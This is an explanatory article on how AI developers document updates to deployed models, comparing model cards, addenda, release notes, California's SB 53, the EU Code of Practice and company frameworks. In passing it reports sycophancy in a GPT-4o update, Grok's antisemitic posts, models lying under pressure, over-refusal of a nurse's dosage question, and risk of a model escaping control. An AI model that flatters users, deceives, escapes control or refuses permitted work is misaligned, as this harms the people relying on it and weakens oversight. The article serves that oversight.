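# Safety documentation for updated versions of AI models already in use

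## What changes when a model is updated, and which documents record it

Developers of large AI models commonly publish a safety document, usually called a model card or system card, when they release a model. In it, they report what the model can do, how they tested it for safety and what limits they found. Some months later, when the model is already in products, the developer may train it further and offer the result under the same product name, while the published card still describes the first version. The developer could then write a new card, add a short supplement to the old one, mention the update in a list of product changes, or tell the public nothing.

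What an update changes, and where that is recorded, matters most to people who have built something on the model. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a civil-society group, describes a hypothetical healthcare start-up that runs a mental-health assistant on another company's model. After a seemingly routine update, the assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of giving clinical guidance, and the start-up has to withdraw its product. The leading developers released a handful of new models in 2024 but, by the group's account, updated them hundreds of times, so anyone who reads only launch documents will miss most such changes.

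### How a developer makes a new version

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets these weights automatically. Two versions with different weights are technically different models, even if a company sells both under one name.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer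 rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes much less computation but a good deal of human labour, and a developer can redo it without repeating pre-training.

OpenAI described how it updates its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its staff start from a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then give the model prompts, score its responses with a set of reward signals (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. How much each signal counts shapes the model's final behaviour. In the year after May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. For each update, staff often tested many minor adjustments separately, then combined them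 into one new version and evaluated it.

An update can be large even when the base model is unchanged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A developer therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold just because only the post-training changed.

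### The model and the product around it

Most people use AI models through a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. If ChatGPT answers differently from last week, OpenAI may have changed the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the product places before the user's text), the tools, the amount of computation per answer, the safety filters, or the routing of requests to one model or another. Of these changes, only new weights alter the model itself rather than the product around it.

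OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes, has dated examples of most of these. In October 2025 the company trained GPT-5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, to recognise signs of distress more accurately, and kept the name. In January 2026 it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational. Less than three weeks later it announced another update to GPT-5.2 Instant, for more measured and grounded responses. That entry described only the effect, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the weights changed, which is the first thing to establish when deciding if an old card still applies.

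A faulty system prompt can do serious damage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. An outdated instruction had led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it. xAI traced the fault to a code update late on the evening of 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. On the company's account, the underlying model's card could have been accurate throughout.

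Tools let a model take actions beyond producing text, such as searching the web or running code. Adding a tool can expand what a product does without changing the model's weights. Developers also remove tools, as when OpenAI took canvas, a writing and coding feature, out of GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking in May 2026. It announced the removal in the same entry as a change to GPT-5.5 Instant's response style.

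The amount of computation matters because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can set how long they do this. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally shortened a third, which it restored in February. A developer can also release a longer setting as a separate product. In June 2025, OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, and referred readers to the existing o3 card for safety details because the two share the same underlying model. But o3-pro consistently beat o3 in the company's own tests, so a card that reports abilities at one setting may understate them at another.

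Safety filters are separate software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful content. They can change without notice even where a developer promises a fixed model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights constant for each Claude model name but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities). It adds that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

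In 2025, OpenAI was routing sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to its reasoning models, and in October it began routing them to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead. Since March 2026, it has also used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback for paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Product changes can affect some users and not others. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding tool in the spring of 2026 to three such changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to keep responses short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the instruction, but on one test in a later, broader set, it lowered the scores of two Claude models by 3% each. The API, through which other people's software sends requests to a model,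 was unaffected. Two customers using the same weights could therefore have had quite different experiences, even though both could have looked up the same card.

### Snapshot, checkpoint, alias and redirect

Whether a user receives new weights also depends on the name in the request. In an invented example, a developer saves the weights of its model Heron 2 from time to time during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Most checkpoints are never released. In March the developer offers one to customers as heron-2-2026-03-10. This is a snapshot, a version that is meant not to change. In August, after another round of post-training, the developer offers a second checkpoint as the snapshot heron-2-2026-08-04.

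The developer also offers an alias, heron-2-latest, which points to the March snapshot until August and to the August snapshot afterwards. A program that uses the alias therefore gets new weights without being edited. When the developer later retires the March snapshot, it could either reject requests for heron-2-2026-03-10 or redirect them to the August snapshot. With a redirect, even a customer who chose a dated version gets answers from a different model.

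Developers follow different naming conventions, and the form of a model's name can mislead. Anthropic has told customers that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. Aliases typically move to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though the two names have the same form. Google sorts its Gemini names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says only that stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" name is an alias that may point to a stable, preview or experimental release, and Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the target.

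Providers also handle the retirement of models differently. A request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. This is inconvenient, but it lets the customer know that the model is gone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates and recommended replacements. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models. OpenAI announced this change; otherwise, users could have detected it only from the answers.

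### Card, addendum and release note

The model card is the fullest of the three records a developer can choose from. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses and measured performance. The card would also give the model's date, its version and how that version differs from earlier ones, so that readers could tell whether they had the latest model and match known bugs to the right version. One of the paper's two sample cards compared versions 1 and 5 of a classifier for toxic comments. Version 1 had performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better. The paper concluded that a card needs updating with each new release.

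Model cards have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) covers intended and prohibited uses, training data, security, many pages of ability tests, and assessments of catastrophic risk that the company had committed to in its safety framework (its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks). The people who need such a document are still largely the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind: engineers who build on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people affected by the model who may want a remedy.

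An addendum is a shorter document that supplements an existing card and covers a later version of the model. It normally gives the new version's results, often beside the old ones, and leaves what hasn't changed to the original card, so readers need both documents. Anthropic listed two addenda on the front page of the Claude 3 card, one dated 20 June 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one dated 22 October 2024 for an upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Addenda avoid repetition but can be hard to find. In a later list of its cards, Anthropic put the 3.5 material under Claude 3, where someone searching for the newer model might not look.

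A release note is a brief public notice that a model or product has changed, and it usually contains no safety results. OpenAI's entry for a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was a single sentence about a better follow-up tone and fewer teaser-style phrases. Such notes are for users, software developers and office administrators. OpenAI's note of 26 October 2026 on GPT-6.1 Terra covers what the model is good for, which subscriptions include it and what to call it in the API. The company's notes for November 2026 cover a payment wallet and changes to employees' email addresses. Release notes occasionally report safety matters. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The entry reporting the withdrawal was also one sentence long and gave no figures.

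### Testing again and publishing the results

A developer that updates a model has to decide separately whether it must test the new version again and whether it must publish the results. The first decision depends on how far the change could have altered the model's abilities or behaviour, and the second depends on who relies on the old results and needs to check them. The law can affect both. In California and New York, for example, a developer must publish a new report when it has "substantially modified" a covered model.

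Developers often test updates without publishing the results. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that every candidate version went through safety evaluations that could block its launch, along with hands-on checks by staff and a trial with a small number of users. It described its safety testing in public cards only for "big new launches". After the trouble with its coding tool, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to the tool's system prompt, but did not promise to publish the results.

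Developers can have good reasons not to publish a full card for every update. A card for every change of tone would make the important changes harder to find, and some changes need no new safety tests. But suppose the developer of Heron 2 documents its August version only with a release note about friendlier answers. The developer may have repeated all of the tests in the March card, a few of them, or none, and a customer cannot tell which from the note.

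## What the law requires when a deployed model is modified

The law may require the developer of Heron 2 to write more than a release note. If the company is large and the model is among the most powerful, California requires a public report when the August version is a substantial modification of the March one. The European Union has separate rules, and New York and Illinois will add theirs in January 2027. These laws differ on who decides whether an update is big enough to report and who gets to read the report.

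### California's public report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its rule on updates, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, subdivision (c), requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The developer must do this even if the modified version keeps the old product name.

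AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full act. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so an update can bring a model under the law. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 had used 9 × 10^25 operations by March and another 2 × 10^25 on post-training before August. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the August version above the threshold, which the March version had not reached.

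A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. The act therefore does not cover a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model with a modest amount of computing power, however much the model's behaviour changes.

The duty also depends on what counts as deployment. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Access given mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. The developer of Heron 2 could therefore give the August version to outside testers without publishing anything. It is less clear whether the developer would have to publish if it tried the new version on 2% of its ordinary users, since that is both a test and a release.

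Every frontier developer's report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of these entries will not change when a model is updated, and none of them shows whether the new version is as safe as the old one.

Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident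 must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The report required for an update can therefore omit what users most need to know. If the August version of Heron 2 flattered people or gave worse medical advice, the developer would not have to mention it. The act also does not require a comparison with the previous version. To find a regression, a reader would have to compare the two reports, which would work only if the developer had run the same tests both times.

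A developer can comply with California's law by including the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework, or makes misleading statements about following it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't. The maximum penalty for one missing report is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the risk of bad publicity may matter more than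 the fine.

The Attorney General also has to learn that a modification took place. The act helps a little by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities. These employees might know that the company released a new version without a report when nobody outside the company does.

### Who decides what is substantial

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Under subdivision (a)(6), each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

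California already had a definition of "substantial modification" that it could have used. The California Legislature's *SB 53* opens by summarising AB 2013, an existing law that requires developers to document their training data when they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. AB 2013 defines the term as any update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, expressly including the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Most of the post-training updates in the previous section would probably qualify. xAI's AB 2013 disclosure listed Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 as separate entries.

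The legislature also gave nobody else authority to define "substantially modified". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027. These will cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

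A reasonable case for this arrangement is that developers know better than legislators which changes in training affect risk, and that a fixed definition could be out of date within a year. When Anthropic announced its own framework, it praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures. The danger is that a developer sets the threshold so high that almost no update meets it.

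The act limits that danger in two ways. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly raise its threshold just before an awkward release. Breaking the framework is also a violation, so a company must follow any clear test it writes, though the Attorney General has much less basis for enforcement if the test is vague or missing.

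### The tests in the developers' frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has the most explicit test for when to reassess an updated model. Before a new frontier model's first outside release, Google assesses it against a set of "capability levels", the points at which a model could pose significant or severe risk without protective measures. Google counts a later version as a substantial modification, and assesses it again, if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for regarding the model's risks as acceptable.

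To apply the first condition, Google examines the provenance, size, modality and general benchmark scores of various checkpoints after each post-training run. For the second condition, it may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It compares each checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment. This is sensible because if Google compared each version only with the one before it, many small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering an assessment.

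Google's test is weak because its first condition depends on ability. A version that refused fewer dangerous requests but was no more capable than the last would not meet that condition, so it would not count as a substantial modification under the published test. Google's other procedures, such as monitoring after release, might still catch the problem. Google also judges both conditions itself. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the new version of the framework as an improvement overall but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

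In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of a frontier model. The releases covered include models trained from scratch and significant updates that either use substantially more computing resources than the total for the last version with a published report or cross one of Meta's risk thresholds. They also include significant changes, including new tools, agent software, workflows and kinds of input or output, that materially increase abilities in the areas of risk that Meta tracks.

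This is usefully broader than Google's test because connecting an unchanged model to a code-execution tool or biological analysis software could require a new report from Meta. The computing clause will apply to fewer changes, since post-training usually takes far less computation than the original training run.

Meta also commits to promptly updating an existing report when changed circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment, for example after a major incident or when it releases the weights of a previously closed model. This clause could apply if a model starts refusing fewer requests, even if its abilities have not changed.

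Meta's wording on timing is looser than that of California's statute, which requires publication before or at the moment of deployment. Meta will publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and only "as appropriate" in the listed circumstances. Before a trial on a limited share of users, Meta makes only a preliminary assessment, and only if the version is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic risk. It describes the findings in the report on the eventual release. It is unclear whether this satisfies the California statute, because the question of when a trial counts as deployment is unsettled.

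OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May as an account of how it meets both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. The framework treats the Code's Model Report and California's transparency report as one document, and OpenAI also publishes details of its assessments in system cards. But the framework's rule for updating the report applies to models "subject to the EU AI Act", and there is no separate test for California. Under this rule, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for instance because further post-training has changed the model's abilities or new integrations have raised the risk.

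OpenAI doesn't say in its framework that it uses the same rule in California, though it sells largely the same models in both places and (a)(6) requires each developer to describe how it makes the Californian decision. OpenAI does say that releasing an updated model may prompt a lighter evaluation to see whether a new report is necessary. This is a weak commitment to consider the question, since OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" do such an evaluation.

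xAI's frameworks contain no test for a substantial modification. The one from December 2025 stated that it complied with SB 53, but on updates it promised only to share leading benchmark results with "relevant audiences" upon major new releases, as xAI (2025) put it. The replacement, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says that an updated model may trigger smaller evaluations, which could show that an "evaluation report update" is required. It does not say what result would require one, and it promises to document the results of its assessments without promising to publish them.

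The older xAI framework had two numerical limits that an outsider could have used to judge whether any new version passed or failed. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit was very lenient. The June 2026 framework contains neither limit.

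Anthropic's case is harder to judge from its public statements. It uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. According to the company's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, loss of control, protection of model weights and incident response. The announcement does not mention a test for modified models. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy has a rule about models that are "notably more capable", but that policy remains voluntary. California penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it adopted under the act, but not simply for breaking a voluntary policy.

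Suppose the August version of Heron 2 has the same abilities as the March version but answers more questions about dangerous pathogens. Under Google's test, this would probably not be a substantial modification. Meta would have grounds to update its existing report, and so would OpenAI under its European rule. xAI might run a small evaluation. Under the same law, one company could therefore publish a report and another publish nothing, with both following their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the companies' frameworks in general have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, which seems a fair judgement of how they handle modified models.

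### A dispute over a framework's wording

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new version of its coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was about the extra safeguards that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI, which wrote the policy, interpreted it as requiring these safeguards only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

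OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. The complaint was about missing safeguards, and nobody disputed that OpenAI had published a card. But the same argument could easily arise over "substantially modified". A developer accused of failing to report an update could reply that the critic had misread its test, and explain the correct reading in a document it wrote for the release. An Attorney General would then have to prove that the company broke the rule as the company itself had just interpreted it.

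### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, so a developer with a good model card for California should have most of what New York requires. New York is stricter in other respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

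Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly resembles the other two laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Although the audit would come after an update's release, an auditor with access to internal records could list every version a developer released during the year, see which ones it had reported and ask why it left out the rest. Outsiders in California have no comparable way to check for unreported versions.

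The state laws are similar partly because of what could pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Letting companies write their own trigger fits that pattern.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

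A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each covered model, explaining why it considers the model's severe risks acceptable. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its developer trains further is still the same model, so an update normally leads to a new edition of the existing report. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses a large amount of computation, generally more than a third of the amount used for the original training.

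Measure 7.6 of the Code says when a report needs updating. The general test is whether the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code gives examples:

- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, access to more tools or more computation at the time of use.
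- People use the model differently, or the developer has built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

Google's wording on undermined justifications closely resembles the Code's, but applies only to increases in ability. The Code also covers changes in a model's tendencies, such as a greater willingness to deceive, and several changes that don't alter the weights. A signatory releasing a longer-thinking product like o3-pro would at least have to ask whether its report was still sound.

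If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. After an incident or a discovery, it has a reasonable time to finish them. The updated report must include a changelog that explains how and why the report changed, with a version number and date. California does not require a changelog, though one would make successive reports much easier to compare.

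Even when no particular event requires an update, a signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It need not do so if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each risk.

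OpenAI's framework has a slightly weaker form of this rule. OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether to update, but the first exception requires only that the model's "capabilities have not materially changed". Read literally, this would exempt a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable. A developer that wants a fuller starting point could use the example framework from METR (2025), an evaluation group. It draws mainly on the Code and anyone may copy it, but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

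Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and an updated report within five business days of the confirmed update. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report at once. The AI Office may therefore receive the complete report some weeks after customers receive the model, although the developer must assess the risks before making a deliberate change.

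Under Measure 10.2, signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report and its updates, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish even a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, a category that would include many routine updates. Roughly, a model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause severe harm, it scores no higher than an already accepted model on short tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk.

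The Code's separate Transparency chapter covers general technical documentation. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must revise this documentation when they update a model and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model went on the market. They prepare it mainly for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, so the archive is more useful to investigators than to members of the public who want to know what changed.

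California requires developers to publish a document but lets each developer decide which updates call for one. The EU's Code specifies in some detail which updates require a document, but the full document goes to a regulator. A customer could find no report on the August version of Heron 2 under either system, because the developer judged the change insubstantial under California's law or because the European report was confidential.

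### Objections to the EU rules, and their enforcement

Developers objected to the burden of the Code as a whole. Meta declined to sign, saying the Code went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that steps that slowed approvals or exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Its concern about slower approvals applies directly to the rule that a developer must finish its assessment before releasing a change. A company that updates a model every few weeks would have to fit a full risk assessment into that schedule whenever a change was material.

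Another objection to the six-month rule is that the passage of time doesn't show whether a model has become more dangerous, so a fixed schedule takes safety staff away from models that have actually changed. Anthropic's proposal for an American federal law sets no schedule. It would have developers update their system cards "if models are substantially modified" and calls for "flexible, lightweight requirements". This is close to California's approach in SB 53, and Anthropic's summary of the proposal, like SB 53, doesn't define "substantially modified".

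The Code's exceptions address much of this objection, since a developer whose model hasn't changed has nothing to send. The rule mainly affects models that have changed through a series of updates, each too small to require a report on its own. Google deals with the same problem by comparing every version with the last one it fully assessed. A developer without such a baseline needs another way to make sure it considers the small changes together, and doing so twice a year doesn't seem excessive for its most capable models.

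The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

For a large developer, the European maximum penalty is far above California's $1 million. But the Code isn't a statute, and a developer that departs from Measure 7.6 can try to show that it met the Act's requirements in another way. The company and the AI Office would largely settle that question between themselves. A customer who noticed that a model had changed could complain, but usually couldn't find out whether an updated Model Report existed.

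## Choosing between a new card, an addendum and a release note

The laws mostly leave developers to decide which updates need new safety results. The Future Society, an outside group, tried to sort updates this way in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. It reviewed 143 changelogs (developers' records of what they changed) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It divided the updates into eight types and related each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Its online summary doesn't list the eight types, but the updates it discusses include longer answers, web search, phone apps, developer tools and safety improvements.

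By the group's count, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, because they added features, improved the model's abilities or made it available in more places. Only 4.8% were mainly about safety and security. The updated models also did better on standard tests than at their first release, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning, so a card written at launch would have understated the later model's abilities.

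The study is good evidence that updates are frequent and often consequential, but weak evidence about which ones are dangerous. The 61.1% is the share of updates that could raise risk, and it includes new phone apps as well as more capable models. The study didn't measure how many of these updates did raise risk, or by how much. The figure may also be too low, because a changelog describes what the developer meant to change. For example, no changelog could have revealed that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would make the model flatter its users, because OpenAI didn't intend that. The 4.8% probably understates safety work, since developers can include safety training in a general update or adjust a filter without listing it. Neither percentage works out to a whole number of 143 items, so the group must have used a slightly different base.

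### Publishing safety results for every change

One policy is to publish safety results whenever the model's behaviour changes. The main argument for it is that nobody can reliably predict the side effects of training. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning would shift a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. A developer therefore has to test the new version to find out what the training did. If it already tests every candidate, as OpenAI reports doing, publishing the results takes little extra work.

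Users have their own reasons to want test results published. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is named for a situation in which people can't understand why the same input now produces a different output. A welfare adviser who asks the same question about a client on Monday and Tuesday and gets different answers can't tell whether the developer has corrected a mistake or introduced one. The results wouldn't explain the individual answer, but they would show the adviser that the model had changed and whether it had become more or less accurate.

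The Future Society compares the danger of a bad model update to the CrowdStrike failure, in which a single software update crashed 8.5 million systems. A bad model update is worse in one respect, because it can be much harder to notice than a crash. A model that has become too ready to agree with patients keeps running, and weeks may pass before anyone connects the harm to an update.

The usual objection is that testing takes too much time and effort, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company's original safety policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the delay had let staff improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It doubled the interval to six months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post about the new policy, quotes the company's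 explanation that the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough ones. This is a strong argument against a full assessment with every update, but a much weaker one against a short set of automated tests that a developer can rerun overnight.

Requiring publication before an update could also delay repairs. If a model has started giving dangerous medical advice, its developer should be able to replace it the same day, without first preparing a document. A policy can allow for this by letting developers publish the results within a few days after an urgent fix.

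Keeping readers' attention is harder. The five developers in The Future Society's study together produced about nine changelogs a month, and a hospital that received a table of safety results with each one would probably stop reading them. Developers could help by repeating the same tests in the same order and listing any regressions first.

### Release notes for all but new generations

A developer could reasonably choose instead to write a card only for each new generation of model and cover everything in between with release notes. The most severe risks depend on a model's abilities, which a developer would normally expect to increase most with a new generation. Safety staff could put their effort into one thorough card instead of a dozen thin ones. Engineers could release fixes immediately and restore the previous version if an update went wrong. Most users will never open a card, but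 they would still get a sentence in plain language from the release notes.

The weakness is that the developer decides what to call a new "generation". All the test gains that The Future Society measured came after a model's first release. Lawyers also have trouble defining a new model. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the answers in the European Commission's guidelines as "partial". Restoring an old version helps only after someone notices that the new one is doing harm, and under this policy people outside the company would have no results to examine.

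### A threshold with lighter treatment below it

Most developers' frameworks use some kind of threshold, as does The Future Society's three-tier proposal. Updates that expand a model's abilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. The group's examples are longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's Le Chat and the Gemini app for iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators and developers would encourage updates that improve safety, presumably by requiring less paperwork.

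Tiered documentation lets safety staff spend their time where the risk is. Aviation and medical-device rules work similarly, since substantial modifications trigger a reassessment of the parts they affect. Updates in a lighter tier can still be documented. The AI Act's recital 109, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote, would limit a provider's duties after a modification to that modification, for example by adding information about it to the existing technical documentation, which is in effect an addendum.

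But the proposed tiers sort updates by their visible type, which can give odd results. Putting an unchanged model into an iPhone app would require a comprehensive assessment. Retraining the model to be more agreeable might count as a minor improvement and not require one, even though the group opens its case for oversight with that kind of update to GPT-4o. The safety tier has a similar gap, because training a model to refuse more requests about drugs may also make it refuse to tell a nurse the correct dose.

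Elsewhere the group offers a better test, adapted from the EU Code's treatment of models derived from safe ones. A developer need not start its assessment from scratch if an update neither increases the model's abilities nor weakens its safety features. A model that had become easier to misuse would fail the second condition, but the developer has to run at least some safety tests on every new version to find this out. The most defensible policy is therefore to set a threshold for full assessments and to run a short, published set of tests whenever the weights change.

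### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained an unusually exact threshold. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model, to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive one. The model qualified if it met either of two conditions:

- On automated tests in areas relevant to severe risk, it had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute.
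- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of improving its performance had accumulated.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new training method gets the same test performance from half the computation, it doubles effective compute. To apply the measure, Anthropic would estimate how much more computation the old model would have needed to match the new one's performance, so a fourfold increase in effective compute doesn't mean a fourfold increase in test scores.

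Anthropic planned to track this measure during pre-training and called the method an open research question. It had no comparable measure for later improvements, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better agent software, so it used calendar time. Calendar time was crude, because six months counted the same however much work was done in them, but anyone could check it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither condition.

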